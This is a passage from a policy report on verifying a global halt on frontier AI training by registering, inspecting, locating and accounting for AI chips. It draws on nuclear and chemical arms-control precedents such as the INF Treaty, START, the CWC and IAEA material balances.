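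Scher and Thiergart would have data-centre operators register the chips they own and where those chips are. Each sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to put in place.

Wasil and colleagues propose that each chip above a certain speed have a unique identifier, and that inspectors compare the identifiers they find with the declared inventory. They also suggest building automatic location tracking into chips, but warn that chips already in circulation don't have it. Owners would have to add it to those chips or gradually retire them.

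*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses a registry as one possible control when one country transfers chips to another. Its distinction between authentic and complete information is more useful here. A government can show that the chips on its list are real by letting inspectors see them. Showing that it has no others is much harder, and in some fields may be impossible.

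*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is the only one of the eight proposals without a location registry. It would instead have chipmakers report how many chips they make and who buys them. This kind of registry does not depend on the buyer's honesty, but it misses private resales. A registry filled in by operators can show which building a chip is in now, if the operator tells the truth. A worldwide halt would need both, with operators supplying the first list and the buyer and seller each reporting every later transfer.

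The United States already requires something similar of the foreign data centres it approves in advance to receive controlled chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that these centres must keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year. Ordinary export rules do not require such logs. A halt would need more frequent reports while the stock of chips is growing so quickly.

### First declarations in earlier treaties

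The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their intermediate-range missiles before the INF Treaty took effect. They signed the treaty in December 1987, with a memorandum that listed each side's missiles and launchers as of 1 November and the location of each base. After the treaty took effect in June 1988, both sides had 30 days to update the figures, and inspectors had the next 60 days to check them. The two governments had already exchanged notes to correct site diagrams and technical errors.

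A more serious gap came to light in 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before the treaty, so it had not listed them as its own. A government could do the same with AI chips by sending them to a friendly country shortly before the count. To prevent this, a declaration could also list every chip a party had sent abroad in the previous year.

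A count can go out of date before a treaty takes effect. START I, which cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, used figures from September 1990 but took effect only in December 1994. By then the Soviet Union had broken up and its weapons were in four countries, which had to supply new data. START I also required individual identification numbers for mobile missiles, which are hard to tell apart. Its successor, New START, required them for all long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed 45 days after it took effect for the first full exchange of data.

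The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI chips because it also covers private companies. Each country has 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons, their locations and the plants that made them. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production plants. Countries must also declare certain commercial chemical plants. The United States did not pass the law it needed for this until October 1998, and submitted its industry declaration in 2000, about three years late. Countries could miss a halt's 120-day deadline in the same way, because many legislatures would need longer than that to pass laws requiring companies to report their chips. Governments would have to pass those laws before the agreement took effect.

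Some countries had to correct their declarations years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Albania found about 16 tonnes of forgotten chemical agent in 2002, and its omission appears to have been an honest mistake. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013 and has amended its declaration many times since, after inspectors found gaps and inconsistencies. Many governments believe it hid part of its programme. An inventory of chips will contain both honest mistakes and deliberate omissions. Letting parties correct their lists without penalty for the first few months would encourage honest owners to keep looking. After that, a party would have to explain why it had missed the chips.

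### Fixing a cut-off date

Suppose a halt begins on 1 January 2027. A rough projection from company accounts puts total chip sales by then at about 53 million H100e. If ownership shares have not changed since the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would own 71% of that, or about 38 million. They could list their sites within days and probably provide serial numbers soon afterwards, since companies with so much expensive equipment need to track it.

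The other 15 million H100e would take much longer. About 9 million of them belong to owners whom nobody has publicly named. Avellar and Grunewald explain that these owners are hard to trace because a few large distributors handle many of the sales, but they sell to small resellers around the world, who then sell to the final customers. Officials would have to ask each reseller for its records and then contact each customer. A list from the five largest owners would not provide much security by itself, because 9 million H100e would be enough for about 30 separate training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, each lasting 100 days.

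Meanwhile, new chips would keep arriving. Sales in the last quarter of 2026 are probably around 11 million H100e, or about 120,000 a day:

120,000 × 120 days ≈ 14 million H100e

Over the 120 days, the factories would add almost as much computing power as everyone outside the five companies had at the start.

All parties need to declare the chips they hold as of the same moment, such as midnight UTC on the first day. If two parties' cut-off dates were a day apart, up to 120,000 H100e could be missing from both lists, four times what a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. Even with a shared cut-off, chips in transit could be missed. If 2,000 GB300s (about 5,000 H100e) left Malaysia on 31 December and reached the United States on 2 January, neither country would list them among the chips it held on 1 January. Requiring the sender to declare chips as "in transit" until the receiver signs for them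 would prevent this.

Chip shipments should also stop until the lists are in. Chips already on the way could go to the nearest declared warehouse, and new chips could wait in counted storage at the factory. A 30-day freeze would leave roughly $53 billion worth of new chips waiting, at the average Blackwell price used earlier of about $14,700 per H100e. Lifting the freeze site by site would cost less, because each data centre could receive new chips as soon as it had filed its own list. The largest companies might then resume deliveries within a week or two.

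The draft by Scher and colleagues contains most of the powers needed for such a freeze, since no chip may move without the technical body's approval. But it also requires the technical body to presume that transfers between parties are acceptable. Negotiators would need to suspend that presumption for the first few weeks.

### Counting before or after an agreement

The draft's timetable has officials register every cluster above 10,000 H100e on Day 1, which they can't do unless they already know where those clusters are. Scher and colleagues therefore expect national authorities to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect. They also describe a possible earlier stage in which the United States and China confidentially tell each other the locations and capacities of their data centres once a year.

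Counting early also makes declarations easier to check. Scher and colleagues think large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see AI as decisive for their security. Most of today's chips were bought by companies with no reason to hide them from a future treaty, so their invoices and delivery records are probably accurate. Records made after negotiations begin will be less reliable.

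A count made before an agreement soon goes out of date unless governments also track new chips. A government would also be giving its rival valuable information without getting a halt in return, and it might have no legal power to make companies take part. Once an agreement is in force, governments can compel owners to report and inspectors can enter buildings, but the longer the count takes, the more time someone has to hide chips or finish a forbidden training run.

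A sensible compromise would be for governments to build the registry early but exchange their data only once an agreement takes effect. Until then, each government could require its own companies to keep lists in an agreed format and practise combining them. Export controls give governments a reason to start now. Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks developed for American exports could later support an international agreement, and they concentrate on methods that would take about a year to introduce.

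### Why a government might leave chips out

Chips that armies and intelligence agencies use will be the hardest to declare, because an inspector who visits a military base to count them may notice other things. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites. They argue that an inspector in an ordinary data centre, using only their senses, would learn little beyond the building's layout, its equipment and how the equipment is connected. Cold War inspectors visited missile bases, which were far more sensitive than data centres. A government that wanted to move chips off a base would have to do so before the cut-off date, because a later move could look like an attempt to hide them.

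Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because a full declaration would show competitors how many chips each cloud company had, which customers were renting them and how many were unsold. To limit this, the public might see only national totals, while the technical body saw addresses and inspectors saw individual lines at the site. A party could also seal its full list with a digital fingerprint, as a chip factory might do with its records, and open single entries on request. But nobody would notice if two sealed lists included the same chip, so the technical body would need to see at least the serial numbers.

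A list of addresses could also be used to choose targets for an attack. The draft permits military action as a last resort against a country that is building superintelligence, and it lists as a benefit that chips in a few known places are easier to disable. A government that feared an attack might therefore keep some chips elsewhere. Secrecy offers little protection to the largest data centres, because anyone can find them in satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to find, so declaring them would expose them more. START I offers a partial answer. The two sides put the coordinates of their weapons in a classified agreement, even though each was aiming missiles at the other.

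Private owners may hide chips from their own government, especially if they bought them from smugglers. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners who hand in their chips. Payment may not be enough for owners who fear prosecution, so governments might also have to offer amnesty for past export offences.

One of the draft's rules could encourage governments to under-declare. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either hand over all its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. The rule is meant to stop a country from joining, waiting and then leaving to build a forbidden model. But a government that thinks it may later want to leave has a reason to keep some chips off the list from the start, because leaving would mean losing every chip it had declared. Removing the rule would make it safe to declare every chip, but would also let a country keep them all when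 it left.

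## Checking a declaration on site and from a distance

A party could file its list on time but give wrong addresses or list machines that do not exist. Inspectors can check the entries by visiting the sites. Between visits, they can use network signals to estimate where the chips are.

### Confirming that a chip is what its label says

An H100 usually sits under a large metal cooler in a server with seven others, so an inspector has to shut the server down and open it to read the chip's serial number. The operator's software can list the serial numbers in a building much faster, but the operator controls that software and could make it display false ones.

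Labels are also easy to copy. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, warns that smugglers can pass an audit by showing non-functional replica servers while the real ones are elsewhere. Giving the server a calculation to run would expose a replica. An H100 running at 60% of its peak 16-bit speed needs about three minutes for 10¹⁷ operations, and an A100 at the same percentage of its peak needs about nine. The inspectors would have to disconnect the server from its network first, or someone could pass the problem to a real chip in another building.

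A speed test shows only the minimum speed a chip can reach. An owner who wanted to understate a fleet's computing power could label B200s as A100s and slow them down for the test. Inspectors would therefore also need to examine the chips themselves, because a B200's two large dies and eight memory stacks are hard to disguise.

Some newer chips allow a quicker check, called attestation. The manufacturer stores a long secret number, called a key, inside each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the manufacturer's records show which chip the signature belongs to. However, someone with physical access may be able to extract the key and use it in another machine. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead. The method recognised previously measured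 GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. If it wrongly rejected one chip in 10,000, a worldwide list of 30 million chips would produce 3,000 false alarms.

### Stopping owners from showing the same chips twice

Chips would be easy to move from one site to another between inspections. A thousand H100s fit into 125 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or roughly 16 tonnes in total, which one large lorry can carry.

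Numbered seals on the servers would expose this if they were hard to copy. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a suitable tag for counting missiles. The tag is made of clear plastic containing reflective flakes, which settle at random in a pattern no one can reproduce. An inspector checks the pattern against a photograph.

Repairs are the main difficulty with seals. If 5% of chips failed each year, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would have to open servers about 14 times a day. Inspectors could live at the largest sites and reseal servers after repairs. Elsewhere, technicians could film each repair and keep the broken part for the next inspection.

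Inspectors could also visit neighbouring sites on the same day, and they should give little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an American bill for asking only for "periodic" inspections, because owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive.

### How many chips to check

Opening every server in the world would take far too long, so inspectors would check a random sample. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency face the same problem with containers of uranium, and use this rule to choose the size of the sample:

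n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of entries on the list, d is the number of false entries the inspectors want to be able to catch, β is the chance they will accept of missing all of them, and n is the number of random checks they need.

Each false entry has a chance of n ÷ N of being in the sample, so the chance of missing it is 1 − n ÷ N. The chance of missing all d false entries is about (1 − n ÷ N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

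Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, so β is 0.05. If 1,000 entries are false, they need about 300 checks:

100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

If only 10 are false, they need about 26,000:

100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 26,000

At 20 minutes per chip, ten inspectors could do 300 checks in a little over a day, but 26,000 would take them about five months. The next table compares the effort with the danger, assuming each false entry hides an H100 running elsewhere at half its peak 8-bit speed.

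| False entries among 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for that many H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,000 | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 2,950 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 300 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 30 | 1.2 days |

Large frauds therefore take few checks to detect, and the ones that take many checks are too small to be of much use at a single site. But a government could spread its false entries out, listing 10 false chips at each of 300 such sites for a total of 3,000. A hundred checks at one site would have only a 1% chance of finding any of them, while a hundred checks at every site would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so inspectors should treat all the sites as one list.

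To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors must make roughly as many checks as three times the length of the list divided by the number of false entries. On a worldwide list of 30 million chips, they would need about 310 checks if 290,000 entries were false, which is the number of H100s in a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP. They would need 3,100 checks for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and 310,000 for a limit of 10²⁴. Inspectors must spread these checks over the whole list. If all the false entries were at one site out of 1,000 and inspectors visited 100 sites, they would have a 90% chance of missing the fraud, however many servers they opened at each.

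The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If half of the replicas passed, inspectors would need twice as many checks. Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If technicians forgot to update the serial number for one entry in 1,000, a sample of 300 would include at least one such error about a quarter of the time. One mismatch can't prove cheating, so inspectors would need to investigate it and usually enlarge the sample.

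### What a sample of the list cannot find

As with factory records, sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list. A site with 110,000 chips could declare 100,000 and pass every check.

Financial auditors deal with this by checking in both directions. They pick items from the accounts and look for them in the warehouse, then pick items in the warehouse and look for them in the accounts. Chip inspectors could do the same. At the site with 110,000 chips, one in eleven would be missing from the list, so checking 32 randomly chosen chips from the racks against the list would give a 95% chance of finding an undeclared one. The inspectors would need access to every room, including storerooms, and even then the method works only in buildings they know about.

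### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification lets inspectors check where a chip is without visiting it. GPS does not work well in data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and most proposals instead rely on how long signals take to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the round trip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this method as less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

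Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away, assuming the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals through air are about 50% faster, so a cautious inspector would allow for 450 kilometres. The chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

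AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 trusted servers could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy, and that Nvidia would only need to update the basic software built into its chips. IAPS estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

Without the signature, any computer near the trusted server could reply in the chip's place. If an owner extracted the key from a chip, a small computer in Singapore could use it to sign the replies while the chip trained a model in a secret data centre elsewhere.

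### Accuracy and cost

The most thorough assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that the team judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies passed all four tests. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a location from nearby networks all fell short on security, and some had other weaknesses.

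The team then compared the costs of the two successful methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than timed replies. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

That result is about smuggling, where any chip in the wrong country is worth finding. A halt would require much more precise locations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure that timed replies are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which corresponds to a timing difference of about a third of a millisecond. Northern Virginia has well over a hundred data centres within that distance of one another. An owner there could move 1,000 chips from a monitored hall to an undeclared warehouse ten miles away without visibly changing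 the replies.

Treaty inspectors could improve on this by putting a trusted server inside each declared data centre. Even then, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond in the chip and its network equipment would add 10 kilometres to the possible distance between the server and the chip. To locate chips more precisely, inspectors would have to rely on seals and visits.

Timed replies also don't show who is using a chip. A company in Beijing could rent a GPU in Malaysia, and the replies would correctly place the GPU in Malaysia. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply at all. If 1% of 30 million chips didn't reply on a given day, inspectors would have to account for 300,000 chips, most of them probably broken, in storage or under repair.

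The two approaches work best together. Seals and visits establish which building a chip is in, and timed replies can then show within hours if someone has moved it to another country. If all the chips on a list had to reply at the same time and their keys stayed secret, an owner also could not use one chip to answer for two entries.

### What Nvidia and the United States require

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced compulsory location checks for neoclouds outside the United States. The checks use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export control audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines data from the servers with the time signals take to travel. Nvidia had reportedly taken a smaller step earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens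 tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes how it required cloud companies in the region to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status.

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is about 0.3% of 30 million chips, and fewer than the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would make up only 0.6% of the 42 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of September. Coverage will grow, but Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it applies to or what happens to companies that refuse. Nvidia will also continue to check chips in person at customers' sites.

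The US Commerce Department's new remote-access rules address the remote users whom location checks can't identify. They cover the use of chips over the internet, which doesn't require shipping them across a border. The rules took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that they apply to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia says it will follow the rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

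The Chip Security Act would go further by making some form of location check compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. As of early December it was not yet law, but Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, supported adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group probably includes the Chip Security Act. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the Act to the defence bill discourages debate about it.

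Under the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be timed replies, but on-site audits would also be enough. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (MIT Technology Review, cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

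Even if it passed, the Act would be of limited help to a halt, because it covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and about 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An international agreement would need the same checks there, and American companies would have to accept trusted servers overseen by someone other than their own government.

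### Objections from China and chips without tracking

China has already objected to the idea of American companies tracking its chips. In summer 2025, its cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denied this, saying in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit such features (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

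Location checks can work without a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that the bill does not require one and that the software would not reveal what a chip was computing. China might still worry that an update that adds tracking could add other functions. A shared system would therefore need software that both sides could read and trusted servers that neither controlled alone.

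The United States would have the opposite worry about Huawei's Ascend chips. If Huawei kept copies of the chips' signing keys, it could sign replies for chips that were not where they appeared to be, and Beijing could order it to do so. So American inspectors would probably want to see the chips in person.

Many other chips would also need visits, at least at first. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. GB200 and GB300 chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so up to 60% came from chips that Nvidia's system can't attest, including Nvidia's Hoppers and all of Google's and Amazon's own chips. Blackwell's share has grown since then, but a cheater would presumably hide the chips that can't sign a reply.

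## Comparing what was made with what was declared

Inspectors can test whether a set of declarations is complete by subtracting every chip they can account for from the number that factories made:

unaccounted-for chips = made − proven destroyed − declared and checked

The number of chips made comes from makers' records or outside estimates, the number destroyed from certificates of destruction, and the number declared from the parties' lists, once inspectors have sampled them. The lists must include unsold chips and chips in transit, or those chips will appear to be missing.

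Take the stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, treat every chip in it as an H100. Suppose owners can prove that they destroyed 600,000 and inspectors have confirmed 19.2 million:

20,000,000 − 600,000 − 19,200,000 = 200,000

Each of the three terms has an error, though, so the true number of missing chips could be much higher or lower than 200,000.

### How the errors combine

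If the errors in the three terms are independent of one another, they partly offset each other, and the combined error is the square root of the summed squares:

combined error = √(made² + destroyed² + declared²)

Errors of 3,000 and 4,000, for example, combine to 5,000 rather than 7,000. Squaring also makes the largest error dominate.

Errors within a term add up in full when they share a cause. Suppose an analyst estimates production at 1.25 million chips in each of 16 quarters, and each estimate could be wrong by 250,000. If the errors are independent, they partly offset each other, and the error in the total is 250,000 × √16, or 1 million. If they all come from one wrong assumption about prices, every estimate is wrong in the same direction, and the error in the total is 250,000 × 16, or 4 million.

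An error that affects both the production total and the declared total mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Huawei's Ascend 910B could count as 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. If Huawei had made 300,000 of them and China had declared 290,000, using the higher rate instead of the lower would raise the production total by 36,000 H100e but the remainder by only 1,200. This is another reason to subtract physical chips, model by model, and convert the remainder to H100e afterwards.

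The same cancellation can hide cheating. If a government removes 50,000 chips from both the factory's records and its own declaration, the two totals still match.

### Three versions of the same sum

All the errors in the table below are assumptions, and each gives a range that should contain the true number about 95% of the time. The ±10,000 for declared chips is roughly what inspectors could justify after checking 5,800 entries at random and finding none false.

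| Evidence | Made | Destroyed | Declared | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimates of production | ±4,000,000 | ±10,000 | ±10,000 | ±4,000,000 |
| Manufacturers' records | ±20,000 | ±10,000 | ±10,000 | ±24,000 |
| Manufacturers' records, but failed chips poorly documented | ±20,000 | ±400,000 | ±10,000 | ±400,000 |

If production is estimated from public data, that estimate causes almost all of the error in the number of missing chips, so better inspections would barely reduce it. The number missing could be anything up to 4.2 million. The bottom of the range is negative, which would mean that parties had declared more chips than were made. The error is 14 times the 290,000 chips needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

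Koopmanschap and Barten do a rough version of this calculation. They start with the chips that have no known owner and subtract those they think investigators could still trace, which leaves about a million. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because any error in the production estimate carries over to it. If factories made 10% more than estimated, the starting figure would be 2 million H100e too low.

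With manufacturers' records, the remainder becomes 200,000 ± 24,000 chips, so chips are almost certainly missing. The error is just small enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which allows the count to miss at most 29,000 chips. Production is still the largest source of error, but other sources now matter too.

In the third case, nearly all the uncertainty comes from broken chips. If 1% to 5% of chips fail each year, between 200,000 and 1 million of the 20 million would have failed by the end of 2025, or 600,000 ± 400,000. The remainder could be anything from zero to 600,000, and the error is too large even for a limit of 10²⁷. Perfect production records would reduce the error by only about 500 chips. Inspectors could subtract only the failures that owners could prove, but if owners could prove just 200,000, the remainder would rise to 600,000 and inspectors could not tell which of those chips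 were in landfill.

Stricter limits need far better records of every kind. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the combined error can be no more than 2,900 chips, which allows about 1,700 in each term. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows about 170 in each term, or less than one chip in 100,000.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar sum for decades to check that nobody has taken uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

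MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, separates another 800 from used fuel and ships out 790. According to its books, 110 kilograms should remain, but the operator measures 105, so the MUF is 5 kilograms.

That does not prove theft, because nobody can exactly measure the plutonium in a processing plant. It is a bulk material, dissolved in liquids and stuck to the insides of pipes. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1% at plants of this kind, which is 8 kilograms on 800. A non-zero MUF is therefore normal, and it can be negative. For countable items, the IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero and investigates anything else, though the cause may be only an accounting mistake.

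The IAEA judges whether a discrepancy is dangerous by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture. For a halt, the equivalent would be the number of chips needed to complete a forbidden training run in a given time, such as 29,000 H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

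A significant quantity stays the same however much material a plant handles, so large plants are harder to check. With a 1% measurement error, a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year is typically off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The growing chip stock has the same problem. A 0.1% error in production was 20,000 chips at the end of 2025 but 42,000 by September 2026, which is too much for a limit of 10²⁶.

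The IAEA also lists ways to hide a theft from this calculation. One is to repeatedly take amounts small enough to pass for measurement error, until they add up to a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore add up the MUF over several periods, because measurement errors should tend to cancel while repeated thefts accumulate. Another way is to overstate how much material left the plant, for example as waste. A chip owner could do the same by reporting working chips as broken.

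### South Africa's first inventory

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In October it gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material, which did not mention the weapons. The IAEA's member states had asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

The main test was a balance for the plant that had made the highly enriched uranium. Enrichment divides natural uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the uranium-235 that bombs need, and a much larger amount of depleted uranium. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere:

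uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + in the depleted uranium + losses

If South Africa had left some of the product off its list, the right-hand side would have been too low. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors did find an "apparent discrepancy". They thought poor accounting might explain it, because the plant's managers considered depleted uranium nearly worthless and had no formal programme for checking how it was measured.

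Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explained that the plant had filled more than 270 cylinders with depleted uranium, which together contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did. A small percentage error in measuring the waste could therefore look like a large amount of missing bomb material. Poorly documented broken chips have the same effect in the third version of the chip sum.

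The inspectors also used electricity consumption and records of which parts of the plant had been running to judge how much it could have produced. Luckily, many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require operators to keep them for only five years. But the government withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

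Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. The nuclear material in them was already on the list. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that South Africa had melted it into ingots and presented them as part of its initial inventory. Inspectors could use the balance to test how much uranium existed, but not to find out what it had been used for.

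After the announcement, the inspectors examined many thousands of operating records and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. These explained much of the discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the balance was consistent, given the normal uncertainties of such old records. According to Stumpf, comparing the records with declared output took 21 months, even though South Africa had invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason".

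The inspectors left some questions open. They gave lower priority to a discrepancy at a second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, and they found no records of the natural and depleted uranium in South Africa's experimental devices, because its weapon makers had regarded it as ordinary metal. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material. Part of the delay was legal, since that conclusion requires an additional agreement, which South Africa adopted in 2002.

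### North Korea's first inventory

North Korea submitted its inventory in May 1992. It declared a small quantity of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the separation. The mixture of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in a reactor, and the waste carries traces of the same history, so the two should have matched, but they did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a statement to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested several separation operations instead of one, but inspectors could not tell from it whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

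The IAEA looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images showed two likely storage sites. At one, landscaping had hidden the lower floor of a building. At the other, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

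North Korea said both sites were military and refused to let inspectors take samples there. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection, which its agreement with North Korea allowed if the available information was inadequate. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. Nearly a decade later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was complete.

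The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that North Korea was in non-compliance because it denied access to information and sites. The mismatch alone did not lead to that finding. Blix told the Security Council that errors in such declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. South Africa also had a discrepancy, but it kept its records and buildings open until inspectors could explain most of it.

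### How far the comparison holds for chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one important way, because they can be counted individually. Most recent chips come from a few factories that keep detailed records. Where serial numbers exist, inspectors can compare the list of chips made with the list declared, instead of subtracting one uncertain total from another. They can then identify each missing chip by its model, production date and first buyer. Inspectors in South Africa made a similar comparison on a small scale when they matched identification numbers on surviving weapon parts to the builders' log books.

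The model of a missing chip matters because chips become outdated, whereas plutonium effectively does not. A missing B200 matters about seven times as much as a missing A100.

Chips are harder in other respects. South Africa's uranium records belonged to a few state organisations, whereas private companies around the world buy and resell chips. Plutonium needs more processing in special facilities before it becomes dangerous, but a chip works in any building with enough power and cooling. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors can't dismiss small groups of missing chips.

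Nothing inside a declared chip, such as an H100, also shows whether its owner has others elsewhere, whereas North Korea's nuclear waste revealed plutonium that inspectors had never seen. The closest equivalent for chips is a surplus of parts, such as the unattributed memory that pointed to China's stockpile.

The number of chips that can go missing without undermining a halt falls as training methods improve, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is a fixed amount.

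### What to do with an unexplained remainder

If the manufacturers' records are good and the comparison still shows a gap of 200,000 ± 24,000 chips, governments would have to respond without knowing whether fraud, smuggling or lost paperwork caused it.

An amnesty for late declarations is the easiest first step, and it makes the remaining gap easier to interpret. Suppose 150,000 of the missing chips belong to owners who made mistakes or fear prosecution, and a government is deliberately hiding the other 50,000. If the amnesty brings in 80% of the first group, 80,000 chips will still be missing, but the government's share will have risen from 25% to more than 60%. The amnesty needs a firm end date, because otherwise a government could wait until inspectors were close to finding its chips and then declare them as a late correction.

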